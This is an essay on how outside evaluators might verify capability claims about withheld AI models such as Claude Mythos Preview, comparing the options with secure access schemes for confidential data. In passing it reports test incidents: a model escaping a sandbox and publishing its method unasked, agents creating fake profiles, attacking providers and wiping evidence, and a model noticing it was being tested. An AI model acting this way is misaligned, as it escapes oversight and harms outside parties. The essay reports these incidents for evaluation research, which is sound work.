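# How outsiders can verify capability claims about AI models that their developers withhold

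## Withheld models and the claims made about them

An AI developer normally publishes test results for a new model on the day it puts the model on sale, and anyone who doubts the results can buy access and rerun the tests. When a developer withholds a model, it reports what the model can do but keeps it from the public or gives access only to organisations it chooses, so most outsiders cannot check the results. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and described as exceptionally skilled at breaking into software.

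According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a machine) better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan a general release. Through a programme of the same name, it gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay for access. Their job was to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, not to check Anthropic's description of the model. However, Anthropic reported in the system card, a long technical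 document published with the announcement, that it had also lent versions of the model to outside testers, including government bodies.

OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it presented the text generator GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but withheld the trained model for fear of misuse. It then released the model in stages until the largest version was public.

Access to the Mythos models has widened since April. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts that Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, two months after the announcement. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 and everyone else could buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The public can therefore now use almost all of the model's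 abilities except the ones in dispute.

Critics objected more to the evidence than to the restriction. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" and pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint about false alarms and added that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing automated security tools. She thought withholding the model, which Anthropic presented as a public service, hindered experts who might have validated the claims. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, went further and proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody independent had verified them.

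The programmer Simon Willison disagreed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was warranted. He had been reading maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from rubbish to mostly real. Their accounts are good evidence about AI models in general in early 2026, but only indirect evidence about Mythos.

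The argument changed little over the following months. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that the company's progress report still amounted to "trust us", and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader, Chris Drake, rightly replied beneath the post that Schneier could not make that claim either without the unreleased data.

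### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's documents contain at least four kinds of claims, and each needs a different kind of check. Part of the trouble is that people argued about these claims as if they were all alike.

An *existence* claim states that the model did something at least once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical report (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by sending it a few malformed packets. Willison confirmed that the flaw was real and old by finding the 25 March 2026 fix in OpenBSD's public list of corrections, tracing it to the changed line, and seeing that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He could not check the claim that the model found the flaw with no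 human help after the opening prompt. To check that, an outsider needs a trustworthy record of the run or the model itself.

Even Willison's check was impossible for most of the findings, because software maintainers had so far repaired less than 1 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and published cryptographic hashes as a stopgap. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already held that exact document in April. The hash cannot show whether a model or a person wrote the document, or how many attempts failed.

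A *rate* claim gives the share of attempts that succeed, so it needs a denominator. Anthropic's best-known rate is that its contracted security experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Those reports were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about four percentage points, does not apply. Anthropic had another copy of the model remove unreal or trivial reports, then sent the most severe findings to the experts first. The figure also measures agreement about severity, whereas Schneier wanted to know how often the model reports a flaw that does not exist.

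How much that gap matters depends on the type of flaw. For errors in how a program handles memory, the automatic tool AddressSanitizer separates real crashes from false reports, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in their work on the video library FFmpeg. They have no such tool for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, and acknowledge that they can't validate those findings with near-perfect accuracy. The critics' complaint is therefore strong for logic errors but fairly weak for memory errors, which made up most of the published examples.

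To verify a success rate, an outsider would want a list of tasks fixed before the run (preferably by someone other than the developer), the number of attempts at each task, the scoring rule, and every outcome, including failures. Cost claims should also cover every run. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total, and the published account warns that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight.

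A *comparison* claim sets one model against another. The most widely repeated figure was 181 to 2. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had managed two in several hundred attempts. The system card describes a formal version of this test, with 250 trials, five from each of 50 groups of crashes, in a stripped-down engine that lacked the browser's process sandbox (the barrier that confines a compromised page) and some other defences. Almost every successful run exploited the same two flaws, so 181 is the number of successful attempts, not of different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

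In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, among other things, to the missing sandbox, and concluded that Anthropic had shown a proof of concept and no immediate threat. The sandbox objection is fair for the Firefox figure but does not apply to the technical report's attacks on previously unknown flaws, which according to Carlini and colleagues worked against systems with all their defences switched on.

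The size of the lead also depends on the yardstick. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's own scores: 83.1 per cent against 66.6 for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, but 94.5 against 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions. Verifying a comparison takes both models, the same tasks, the same tools and the same budget. An outsider who had the test files could have rerun the Opus half of the Firefox experiment, since Opus 4.6 was on sale. The Mythos half needs Mythos. (The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that did have access, found "a step up over previous frontier models", in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted.)

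A *ceiling* claim states what a model cannot do, and is the hardest kind to verify. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not yet speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic had also interviewed the people behind its recent advances, who credited human work. It called those interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the research is secret. Anthropic judged that the successor model, Mythos 5, fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

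A run of failures cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a hundred failures, the rate could therefore still be 3 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who made a thousand attempts could expect about thirty successes. The bound also holds only for the prompts, tools and budget used in the test, and someone else may know prompts that work better.

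### What an outsider would have to test

Researchers call the work of bringing out a model's best performance *elicitation*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year or so, lists the main methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting the settings that control randomness, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building software that gives it tools and repeated attempts. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker would achieve. An evaluator who tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will overstate the model's ability, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

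Elicitation results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A model consists of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone who copies them can run it. During training, a developer saves successive versions, called *checkpoints* or snapshots, whose abilities may differ. Developers also keep versions without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful only". When a version with safeguards refuses a task, testers learn little about what the weights can do once somebody defeats the safeguards, so a test of the most a model can do should use a version without them.

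Once the version is settled, an outsider can attempt two checks. *Reproduction* means running the developer's own test on the same checkpoint with the same settings to see whether it gives the reported number. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the match will be statistical. Reproduction catches plain mistakes, such as scoring errors. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that earlier scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, might not match its new ones because it had found correct solutions marked wrong. *Replication* means testing the same claim in a new way, for instance by having the model attack a browser other than Firefox. A result may be reproducible but fail to replicate if the original test happened to suit the model.

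The depth of access limits how far either check can go. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | What this adds | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Finds dangerous abilities before release, but results depend heavily on the evaluator's elicitation | Least exposure |
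| Grey-box | Also see the probability of each possible next token and some internal activity; train the model further on chosen data | Sharper estimates and a more reliable upper bound on ability | Clues to the model's size and design; leaks of methods for bypassing safeguards |
| White-box | See and change all internal activity; set the objective of further training | Can expose abilities that prompting misses altogether | Reverse engineering and, at worst, recovery of the weights |

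Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions and older checkpoints as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only outputs. A developer can therefore grant access to more versions without granting deeper access, or the reverse. A developer can also grant white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, by letting the evaluator work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

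### Where the comparison with restricted data holds, and where it fails

Checking claims about withheld models is similar to checking research based on confidential records. Census bureaus, tax authorities, health services and genomic archives hold records they may not publish. Researchers who want to check findings drawn from those records aren't allowed to take them away. These institutions have had decades to work out who gets access, what they may do with the records and what they may take out, and the problems they ran into are documented. AI developers have barely started on this work. Charnock and colleagues also look to established industries for their experience, and suggest expiring accounts, on-site reading rooms, escorts and logs of everything a visitor opens.

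But an agency restricts data mainly to protect the people in it, while a developer restricts a model because of what it can do and what it is worth. A reviewer at a statistical agency can check a researcher's tables for anything that would identify a person and release the rest. An evaluator of Mythos is trying to get a working attack out of the model, so the best evidence for the claim may be the attack itself, which must not be released. The weights also need protection, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole product.

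Unlike a tax file, which does nothing when a researcher opens it, a model can act. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sealed computer and contact the researcher in charge. It escaped, gained broad internet access and sent the message, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests by the UK institute, agents running on Mythos created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. The same article quotes a commentator who insisted that the agents only did what people had told them to do. Either way, a secure room for a model has to contain the model as well as the researchers who visit it.

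An archive can also freeze a dataset and give every later researcher the same file, whereas a developer may keep training a model while it is being evaluated. A European code of practice recommends 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change so much in that time that the evaluator has tested something other than the product. They ask for stable access, meaning continued use of the same version after newer ones replace it.

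Another difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from their main behavioural tests, that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this share was low enough that its conclusions still held. An evaluator with black-box access could not have measured the share.

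Finally, an AI company has a stake in how its model's test results come out, whereas a census bureau seldom cares about the result of an economist's regression. The company may be tempted to overstate success rates and leads over rivals, which attract customers, and to test gently when making a ceiling claim, which reassures regulators and clears the way for release. This is not evidence that Anthropic did either, but it is a reason to want someone else to check the claims.

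### Three questions for any arrangement

Any method for checking a withheld model from outside must first establish that the model being tested is the one the claim is about. This has already gone wrong with a model on public sale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes independent organisations' attempts to evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt, and the system refused some and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so professional testers could not readily tell which model they were measuring. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent.

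The next question is *whether the evaluator tested the model at full strength*. Anthropic says the outsiders who examined Mythos Preview's research skills worked under severe time limits. In the outside cybersecurity tests, the model's performance was still improving when the token budget ran out. Anthropic therefore presented both sets of results as lower bounds. A lower bound is enough to support a claim that a model can do something, but it is close to useless for a claim about the most the model can do. Time is often the scarcest resource for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

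The remaining question is whether the evaluator may publish freely. Anthropic reports the outside cybersecurity results in its own Mythos Preview system card, in a section that does not name the testers. It does name METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that measure AI capabilities, but says only that it incorporated their findings into its own assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent access keeps developers from picking out their best runs. They also list non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards a developer might reasonably want, but an agreement broad enough to keep an evaluator from publishing a dangerous exploit can also keep it from publishing an embarrassing score. So it matters whether the evaluator must only withhold the details of an attack until someone has repaired the flaw, or also needs the developer's consent to publish the success rate.

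## How restricted data is opened to outsiders, and the equivalent for a model

Agencies that hold confidential records publish the terms on which outsiders may use them, down to whether a visitor may take out handwritten notes. Most of these terms fit one of seven arrangements, which range from the loosest, where the agency gives the researcher a copy of the data, to the strictest, where the researcher sees no records and receives only checked results. Each arrangement has a rough equivalent for a withheld model, though the equivalent sometimes lacks the feature that made the original work.

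People who design such schemes often start from the Five Safes, a checklist that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics drew up in the early 2000s. It asks five questions about any request for access:

- *Safe projects:* is this a proper use of the data?
- *Safe people:* will the researchers follow the rules, and do they know how?
- *Safe settings:* does the place or computer system where they work prevent misuse?
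- *Safe data:* how much could someone learn about an individual from the records themselves?
- *Safe outputs:* could the published results give anyone away?

An agency can relax one safeguard if it tightens another. It can post a survey file online with little concern for who downloads it, provided it has removed enough detail. When researchers need that detail, the agency has to be stricter about who they are, where they use the data and what they take away.

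The checklist carries over to models fairly well. A version with safeguards is "safer data" than a helpful-only version, a terminal with no internet connection is a safer setting, and someone can check an evaluator's results for working attacks before releasing them. But all five questions are meant to protect the owner's secrets, not to protect the researcher from the owner, so a scheme could satisfy all five and still leave an evaluator unsure which model was answering. This gap matters more when the owner has a stake in the result, as an AI developer does.

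### Controlled download

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let approved scientists download human genetic data from the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), with entries mostly from 2017, sets out the steps. A senior scientist chooses datasets and describes the project in at most 2,000 characters. An official authorized to bind the scientist's institution signs the request. A data access committee at NIH then checks whether the proposed use matches what the sample donors consented to. If it does, the scientist downloads the files.

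From then on, NIH relies on a contract. Under the agreement used since January 2025, access lasts one year and is renewable. The scientist may not try to identify anyone or pass the data to people outside the approved request, so a collaborator at another university has to file a separate application. The institution must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it. When the project ends, the institution may keep an encrypted minimum to back up the published findings and must destroy all other copies. The agreement does not provide for a review of results before publication. NIH encourages scientists to publish and asks them to cite the accession number of the exact version of the dataset they analysed.

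For a model, the equivalent is handing over the weights. The evaluator would have white-box access on its own machines, as much time as the contract allowed, and nobody reading its results first. It could also settle which model it had. If the developer had published a hash of the weights along with the original claim, the evaluator could recompute the hash and confirm that the file was the same one. (It would still have to rerun the reported tests to connect the scores to that file.)

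This arrangement gives an evaluator more independence than any other, but it is hard to imagine a developer agreeing to it for a model like Mythos. The developer could penalise a leak under the contract but could not reverse it. Nor could it check remotely whether the evaluator had deleted its copies, just as NIH cannot check this for laboratories. The evaluator would also need enough specialised hardware to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft, and few outside organisations have both.

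### Secure research environments

The usual way to guard against leaks is to keep the data in place and bring the researcher to it. The United States does this through its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, laboratories that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. An applicant first talks to a centre's administrator, who will probably ask for a two- or three-page overview of the questions, datasets, methods and planned output, according to the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026). Reviewers then judge the proposal. The *Proposal Guidelines* of TRDC, a centre in North Carolina, list five criteria: benefits to the Census Bureau, scientific merit, need for non-public data, feasibility and risk of disclosure.

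The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes the next steps. The Bureau swears the researcher to secrecy for life, with the same penalties for disclosure as its employees face (up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine). The researcher works in a laboratory with no internet access, at a computer that has no hard drive and is connected to the Bureau's servers. The Bureau bans laptops and USB sticks from the laboratory. To combine its records with outside data, the researcher must ask Bureau staff to load the file.

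Nothing leaves the laboratory without review, including notes and computer programs. The researcher submits the results with an explanation of the samples behind them. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the centre's administrator checks the request, and a disclosure avoidance officer approves it or takes it to a review board. Until the request is approved, the researcher may not even tell a colleague outside the laboratory whether an effect was positive or negative. The Bureau adds up everything a project has released, so researchers cannot avoid the board by splitting a large request into small ones. The Bureau offers a faster process to researchers who need only the sign and statistical significance of their estimates.

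France lets researchers use a sealed terminal at their own institution to analyse restricted data. *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)* (Gadouche, 2019) describes this system, which Gadouche directs. A committee that includes data producers and representatives of researchers gives an opinion on each project. A government authority then decides, and the department that produced the data must agree. The researcher attends a training session, registers fingerprints and receives a smart card. CASD then supplies the terminal, called the SD-Box, which the institution keeps in a lockable room. The researcher can analyse the data on CASD's servers but cannot print, copy or save any of it.

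Researchers export results through one of two procedures, depending on the data. For some data, CASD's staff check the files first. For others, including health data, the researcher declares that the files meet the rules and receives them automatically, while CASD keeps a copy for five years in case it wants to check later. In both procedures, CASD checks only confidentiality, not the quality of the research.

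An evaluator could work on a model in the same way, in a supervised room or at a locked-down terminal, with any level of access up to white-box. The evaluator could also confirm which model was running, if allowed to hash the weights file on the server and watch the system load it.

The practical problems are different, though. An economist can use standard statistical software, but an evaluator of hacking ability needs target machines, attack tools, software that lets the model use them, and a private set of tasks. If the developer's staff load all this, as the Census Bureau's staff load outside data, they see the tests. Output checking is also harder, because the transcripts may contain working attacks. As the Census Bureau's faster route suggests, the evaluator could publish the number of successes and attempts immediately and hold back the transcripts until someone has fixed the flaws.

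The choice of checker also matters more for a model than for restricted data. CASD is separate from the ministries whose data it holds. In the American centres, the Bureau's own officers decide, and the Bureau keeps some parameters of their rules secret. A developer with the Bureau's powers could block an embarrassing score and call it a security matter. An evaluator would do better with a checker who does not work for the developer and who, as under the French rule, looks only at confidentiality.

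### Sending the code to the data

OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English health records, gives researchers no direct access to the records. According to the paper *OpenSAFELY*, it runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply record systems to doctors, and covers more than 99 per cent of England's population. Typical secure environments let researchers look through the data on a remote desktop. *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* explains that OpenSAFELY doesn't let researchers view the data this way or download it.

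Instead, an approved researcher writes a program that defines the data needed and analyses it. OpenSAFELY supplies dummy data with the same structure as the real records but no real patients, so the researcher can find out whether the program runs. The researcher must put the program online before it can touch real data. The system then runs it and records every action, including who requested it and when, on a public dashboard that the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) describes. (The Bennett Institute is the Oxford University group behind the system.)

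The researcher can read the output files only through a remote desktop on a secure server, using the program shown in the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025). To get the files out, the researcher requests a review, and trained checkers approve them or ask for changes. The Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023) gives a target of seven days. After the files are approved, the rules in OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* let the researcher share the results only with close collaborators until NHS England, which runs the health service, approves wider release.

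DataSHIELD, another system of this kind, analyses data held at several hospitals or research institutes without pooling the records. To compute an average, each site returns a sum and a count. For a regression, the researcher's computer sends every site the current estimate of the coefficients, *β*. Site *k* replies with a vector *U*ₖ, which gives the direction in which changing *β* would improve the fit to that site's records, and a matrix *I*ₖ, which describes how sharply the fit changes. The computer adds up the replies and calculates a new estimate:

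*β*(new) = *β* + (Σ *I*ₖ)⁻¹ Σ *U*ₖ

It repeats this until *β* stops changing. The answer is the same as if all the records had been in one file, but no record has left its site.

In SafeInsights, an American system for education research, the owner of the data has more control. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that the online learning company holding the students' records reviews the researcher's code, runs it and reviews the combined results before returning them. The system was still under development, so Zhang and colleagues built and tested their analysis on a public dataset, in a form they could later submit to a company. Their program returns measures of how well each statistical model predicts students' answers, but no student records.

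For an AI model, the evaluator would send a test program to the developer, which would run it and return the scores. This suits claims that compare models especially well. Two rival developers could each run the same program on their withheld models and return only the number of successes and attempts, without having to show each other their models.

OpenSAFELY's public log would also be worth copying. A log of every run, including the failures, would give outsiders the total number of runs, which they need to check a claimed success rate. It would cover only runs made through the official system, so a developer could still practise in private and submit the model once it did well.

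Having the owner read the code is a safeguard for health records, because a reviewer can spot a program designed to extract patients' details. But with a model, it would show the developer the test questions. OpenSAFELY's rule that code must be public would make this worse, since future models might be trained on the published questions. An evaluator could instead publish a hash of the test program and reveal the program later, but the developer running it could still read it, and the evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran it on the right model. Hardware enclaves are meant to solve the first problem by running a test that the machine's operator can't read.

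Elicitation is also harder, because evaluators normally read a model's failed attempts and adjust their prompts. They could automate part of this by sending a program that tries many prompts on one set of tasks, picks the best and scores it on another set. That should help, but the program can only try ideas the evaluator had before seeing the model.

### Query services

A researcher who needs only a single fact can query a genomic Beacon, which answers yes or no to questions such as "does any genome in this collection have a G at this position on chromosome 13?" The simplest Beacons are open to anyone. Nobody has to check each answer before it is released, because the owner has already decided what an answer can contain.

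Companies offer richer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company sets the price, the number of requests and what each request can return, and can change any of these later. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of X, formerly Twitter, which opened an academic track in 2021 that supplied up to 10 million posts a month and closed it in 2023.

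European law takes some control over access away from the data's owner. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can ask a very large platform to give data to "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A similar rule for models would let a regulator choose the evaluators.

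An API is already the normal way to use a commercial model, so this arrangement would take the least work to set up. Evaluators can also vary their prompts as they go, which they cannot do when they send a finished program to the developer. But a model's answer may be a complete attack program, whereas a Beacon answers with one word and can restrict its answers without making them wrong. A model API restricts answers with filters and refusals, which change the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. The developer can switch the filters off for a trusted evaluator, and then has to rely on the contract and on monitoring the evaluator's requests.

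The evaluator also sees only the model name that the API reports. Testers of Claude Fable 5 have found that a different model may be answering. Asking the same questions at intervals can reveal a sudden change, but it cannot prove that the model is the one the developer announced.

### Artificial data and a validation server

OpenSAFELY's dummy data shows whether a program runs but not what results it will produce on the real records. The US Census Bureau has gone further by making two sets of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. One is based on the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a household survey that the Bureau linked to earnings and benefit records. The other is based on the Bureau's records of American businesses. To make both sets, statisticians fitted models to the confidential records and drew artificial values from those models.

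A researcher with access to the artificial records could explore them freely and obtain provisional results. But artificial records cannot preserve every pattern in the real ones, so the researcher could not tell from them alone which results were real. The validation server was used to check the results. The researcher sent the finished program to the Bureau, whose staff ran it on the confidential records, checked that the output disclosed nothing confidential, and returned it.

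The equivalent is to develop a test on a weaker model that anyone can pay to use, then run it once on the withheld one. For example, an evaluator of Mythos Preview could have developed the test on Claude Opus 4.6. A simpler version needs no working model during development. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a proposal from OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, in which auditors write their code against fake pieces of an AI system and then apply it remotely to the real one. As with OpenSAFELY's dummy data, auditors can use the fake pieces to check whether their code works, but not whether the tasks are any good.

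Running the test only once helps because the evaluator has to fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule beforehand, so neither side can pick the best of several runs. The weaker model's score also provides half of a comparison. The evaluator has to choose the number of tasks carefully, since they cannot add more later. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the model solves about half the tasks, the margin is roughly ten percentage points either way with 100 tasks and five with about 400.

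The weakness is that the withheld model may be interesting because it can do things the weaker one cannot. If the weaker model fails a task every time, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the task is very hard or broken. In seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews, AI researchers brought up abilities that appear only in the largest models. One questioned whether it was worth studying how a model keeps track of variables such as *x* and *y* when the models available for close study could barely do it. Prompts and tools that suit a weak model may also hold back a strong one, so a single run gives only a lower bound on what the strong model can do.

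### A certified third party

To check a published result based on data held in CASD, a journal reviewer used to need the committee's approval and had to travel to CASD for training. The process could take months, and Gadouche reports that in practice nobody did it. In April 2019, CASD began a pilot with cascad, a non-profit certification agency whose reviewer checks results on everyone's behalf.

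CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* explains that the authors request the check themselves by sending cascad their article, their code and a file listing the datasets and software they used. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing the code and the confidential data. An accredited member of cascad's staff runs the code there and compares the output with the article's tables and figures. The process carries a fee and should take at most four weeks. The authors then receive a certificate, and the code and article normally go into a public archive. CASD closes the virtual machine and, as Gadouche describes it, keeps the programs and data in encrypted form for five years.

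This is reproduction in the strict sense, and the reviewer doesn't ask whether the method was sensible.

A certifier could check a developer's announcement in the same way. It would receive the checkpoint, test files, settings and scoring program, rerun the test, and report whether the scores matched within the expected random variation. It could also record a hash of the weights, so that anyone who later received the file could confirm it was the same model. The developer would have to trust only one organisation, which could build up security and expertise over many checks.

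The certifier, however, would not check how well the developer had elicited the model's capabilities. If the developer had made little effort, the certifier would reproduce a result that was too low. The certificate is therefore most useful for rate and comparison claims and nearly useless for ceiling claims. Under cascad's rules, authors decide which article to submit. A developer with the same choice could submit its six best results and leave out the seventh. A better rule would let the certifier choose from everything in the announcement and publish failures as well as passes.

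### Joint research with the data's owner

Outsiders can also work directly with the owner's staff. The staff know what the records mean and where the errors are, and they can open files that an outside applicant wouldn't know about. The outsiders bring ideas and some independence, and both groups are usually listed as authors of the paper. The terms depend on the project. The Census Bureau can give sworn status to someone who joins it on a project, but it stresses that nobody has a right to this status and that the purpose is to further the Bureau's own work.

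For a model, joint research means that outside evaluators work with the people who trained it. This should produce the best elicitation, because the developer's engineers know which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities and can train a special version in an afternoon if the evaluator asks for one. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps in this direction. According to Charnock and colleagues, they have given the British and American government testing institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they are weak.

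This arrangement makes the outsiders less independent, because they rely on insiders to tell them which checkpoint they have and which experiments failed. They may also need the developer's agreement to publish, and they will want to be invited back. A joint paper would be very persuasive if it reported that a model is weaker than its developer announced, since the developer would have put its name to that finding, but less persuasive if it confirmed the announcement.

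### Proposals made for AI models

AI researchers have made similar proposals, mostly as improvements to the query service. Toby Shevlane named the general idea *structured access* in 2022. In the definition that Bucknall and Trager quote, a developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to build "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop the user from doing harm with the system, and from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Like the Five Safes, this definition is about protecting the system from its users, so a developer could meet it without giving an evaluator any way to check the developer's claims.

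Bucknall and Trager studied what researchers would need from such a system by surveying published AI safety research and interviewing twelve researchers. They sorted access into five types: sampling outputs, training the model further, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as the training data. Most evaluation work at the time needed little more than the ability to send prompts automatically, though some ability to train the model further was preferable. The interviewees expected these needs to change as models improved.

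Their recommendation is a *research API*, separate from the commercial service or built on top of it, with five additional features:

- clear information about which model is answering, its size and how the developer trained it;
- the probabilities of possible next tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and control over how the system picks among them;
- stable access to the same version;
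- further training on the researcher's own examples;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

The first and third features help an evaluator establish which model it is testing, although the developer still supplies the information. The others affect how well the evaluator can measure the model's full strength. Probabilities are particularly useful for rare outputs. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can calculate the answer's probability in one pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only when the evaluator can write the answer beforehand, so it suits a test about a known chemical better than a hacking test, where a successful attack can take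 many forms.

Bucknall and Trager left out tools for inspecting and modifying the model's internals, because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature in 2023. They suggested that a board independent of the developer's own research could decide who gets access, much as the French committee considers research projects, and that more trusted researchers could get deeper access. They also admitted that researchers who receive confidential information about a model may not be free to publish results that depend on it.

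In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues added two dimensions to depth of model access, namely how much the evaluator is told about the model and how long the evaluator has. They combined all three into Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, intended to match the grades of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

At AL1, the minimum level, the evaluator gets black-box access, including to helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints, can read the model's reasoning, and can turn the safety filters off. The developer outlines what the model was trained on and how the safeguards work, and gives the evaluator at least 20 business days. AL2 adds further training, token probabilities and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, more than 20 days, and the developer's full internal test reports and transcripts.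 Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could clearly provide AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

They argue that one dimension can partly make up for another. Token probabilities, for instance, give more precise results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But full details of the training data will not reveal a hidden behaviour that only shows up in the model's internals.

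For checking claims, though, the levels combine things an outsider might want separately. Someone checking a success rate has little use for white-box access but needs the full transcripts, because they show the failed attempts. This scheme provides both only at AL3. At AL1, the evaluator may get no more than the developer's assertions about its own tests. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the outsider must still trust the party whose claims are in question. A developer worried about its weights could reasonably offer AL1 access to the model together with AL3 information about the tests, which would work better for checking most claims about success rates.

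### What each arrangement could settle

The table compares the seven arrangements on the three questions that any check of a withheld model must answer. The entries describe what each arrangement could do if both sides kept to its terms.

| Arrangement and its equivalent for a model | Depth of access | Is it the right model? | Did the evaluator test it at full strength? | May the evaluator publish freely? |
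|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled download: hand over the weights | White-box | Yes, if the developer published a hash of the weights with its claim | Yes, given enough hardware, time and skill | Yes, under terms like NIH's |
| Secure environment: supervised room or locked-down terminal | Up to white-box | Yes, if the evaluator may hash the weights and watch them load | Yes, if it can bring its own tools and stay long enough | Only what the output checker releases |
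| Code sent to the data: developer runs the evaluator's program | Whatever the program may reach | Only on the developer's word, unless hardware can prove it | Partly; the evaluator cannot adapt to what it sees | Scores yes, after a check |
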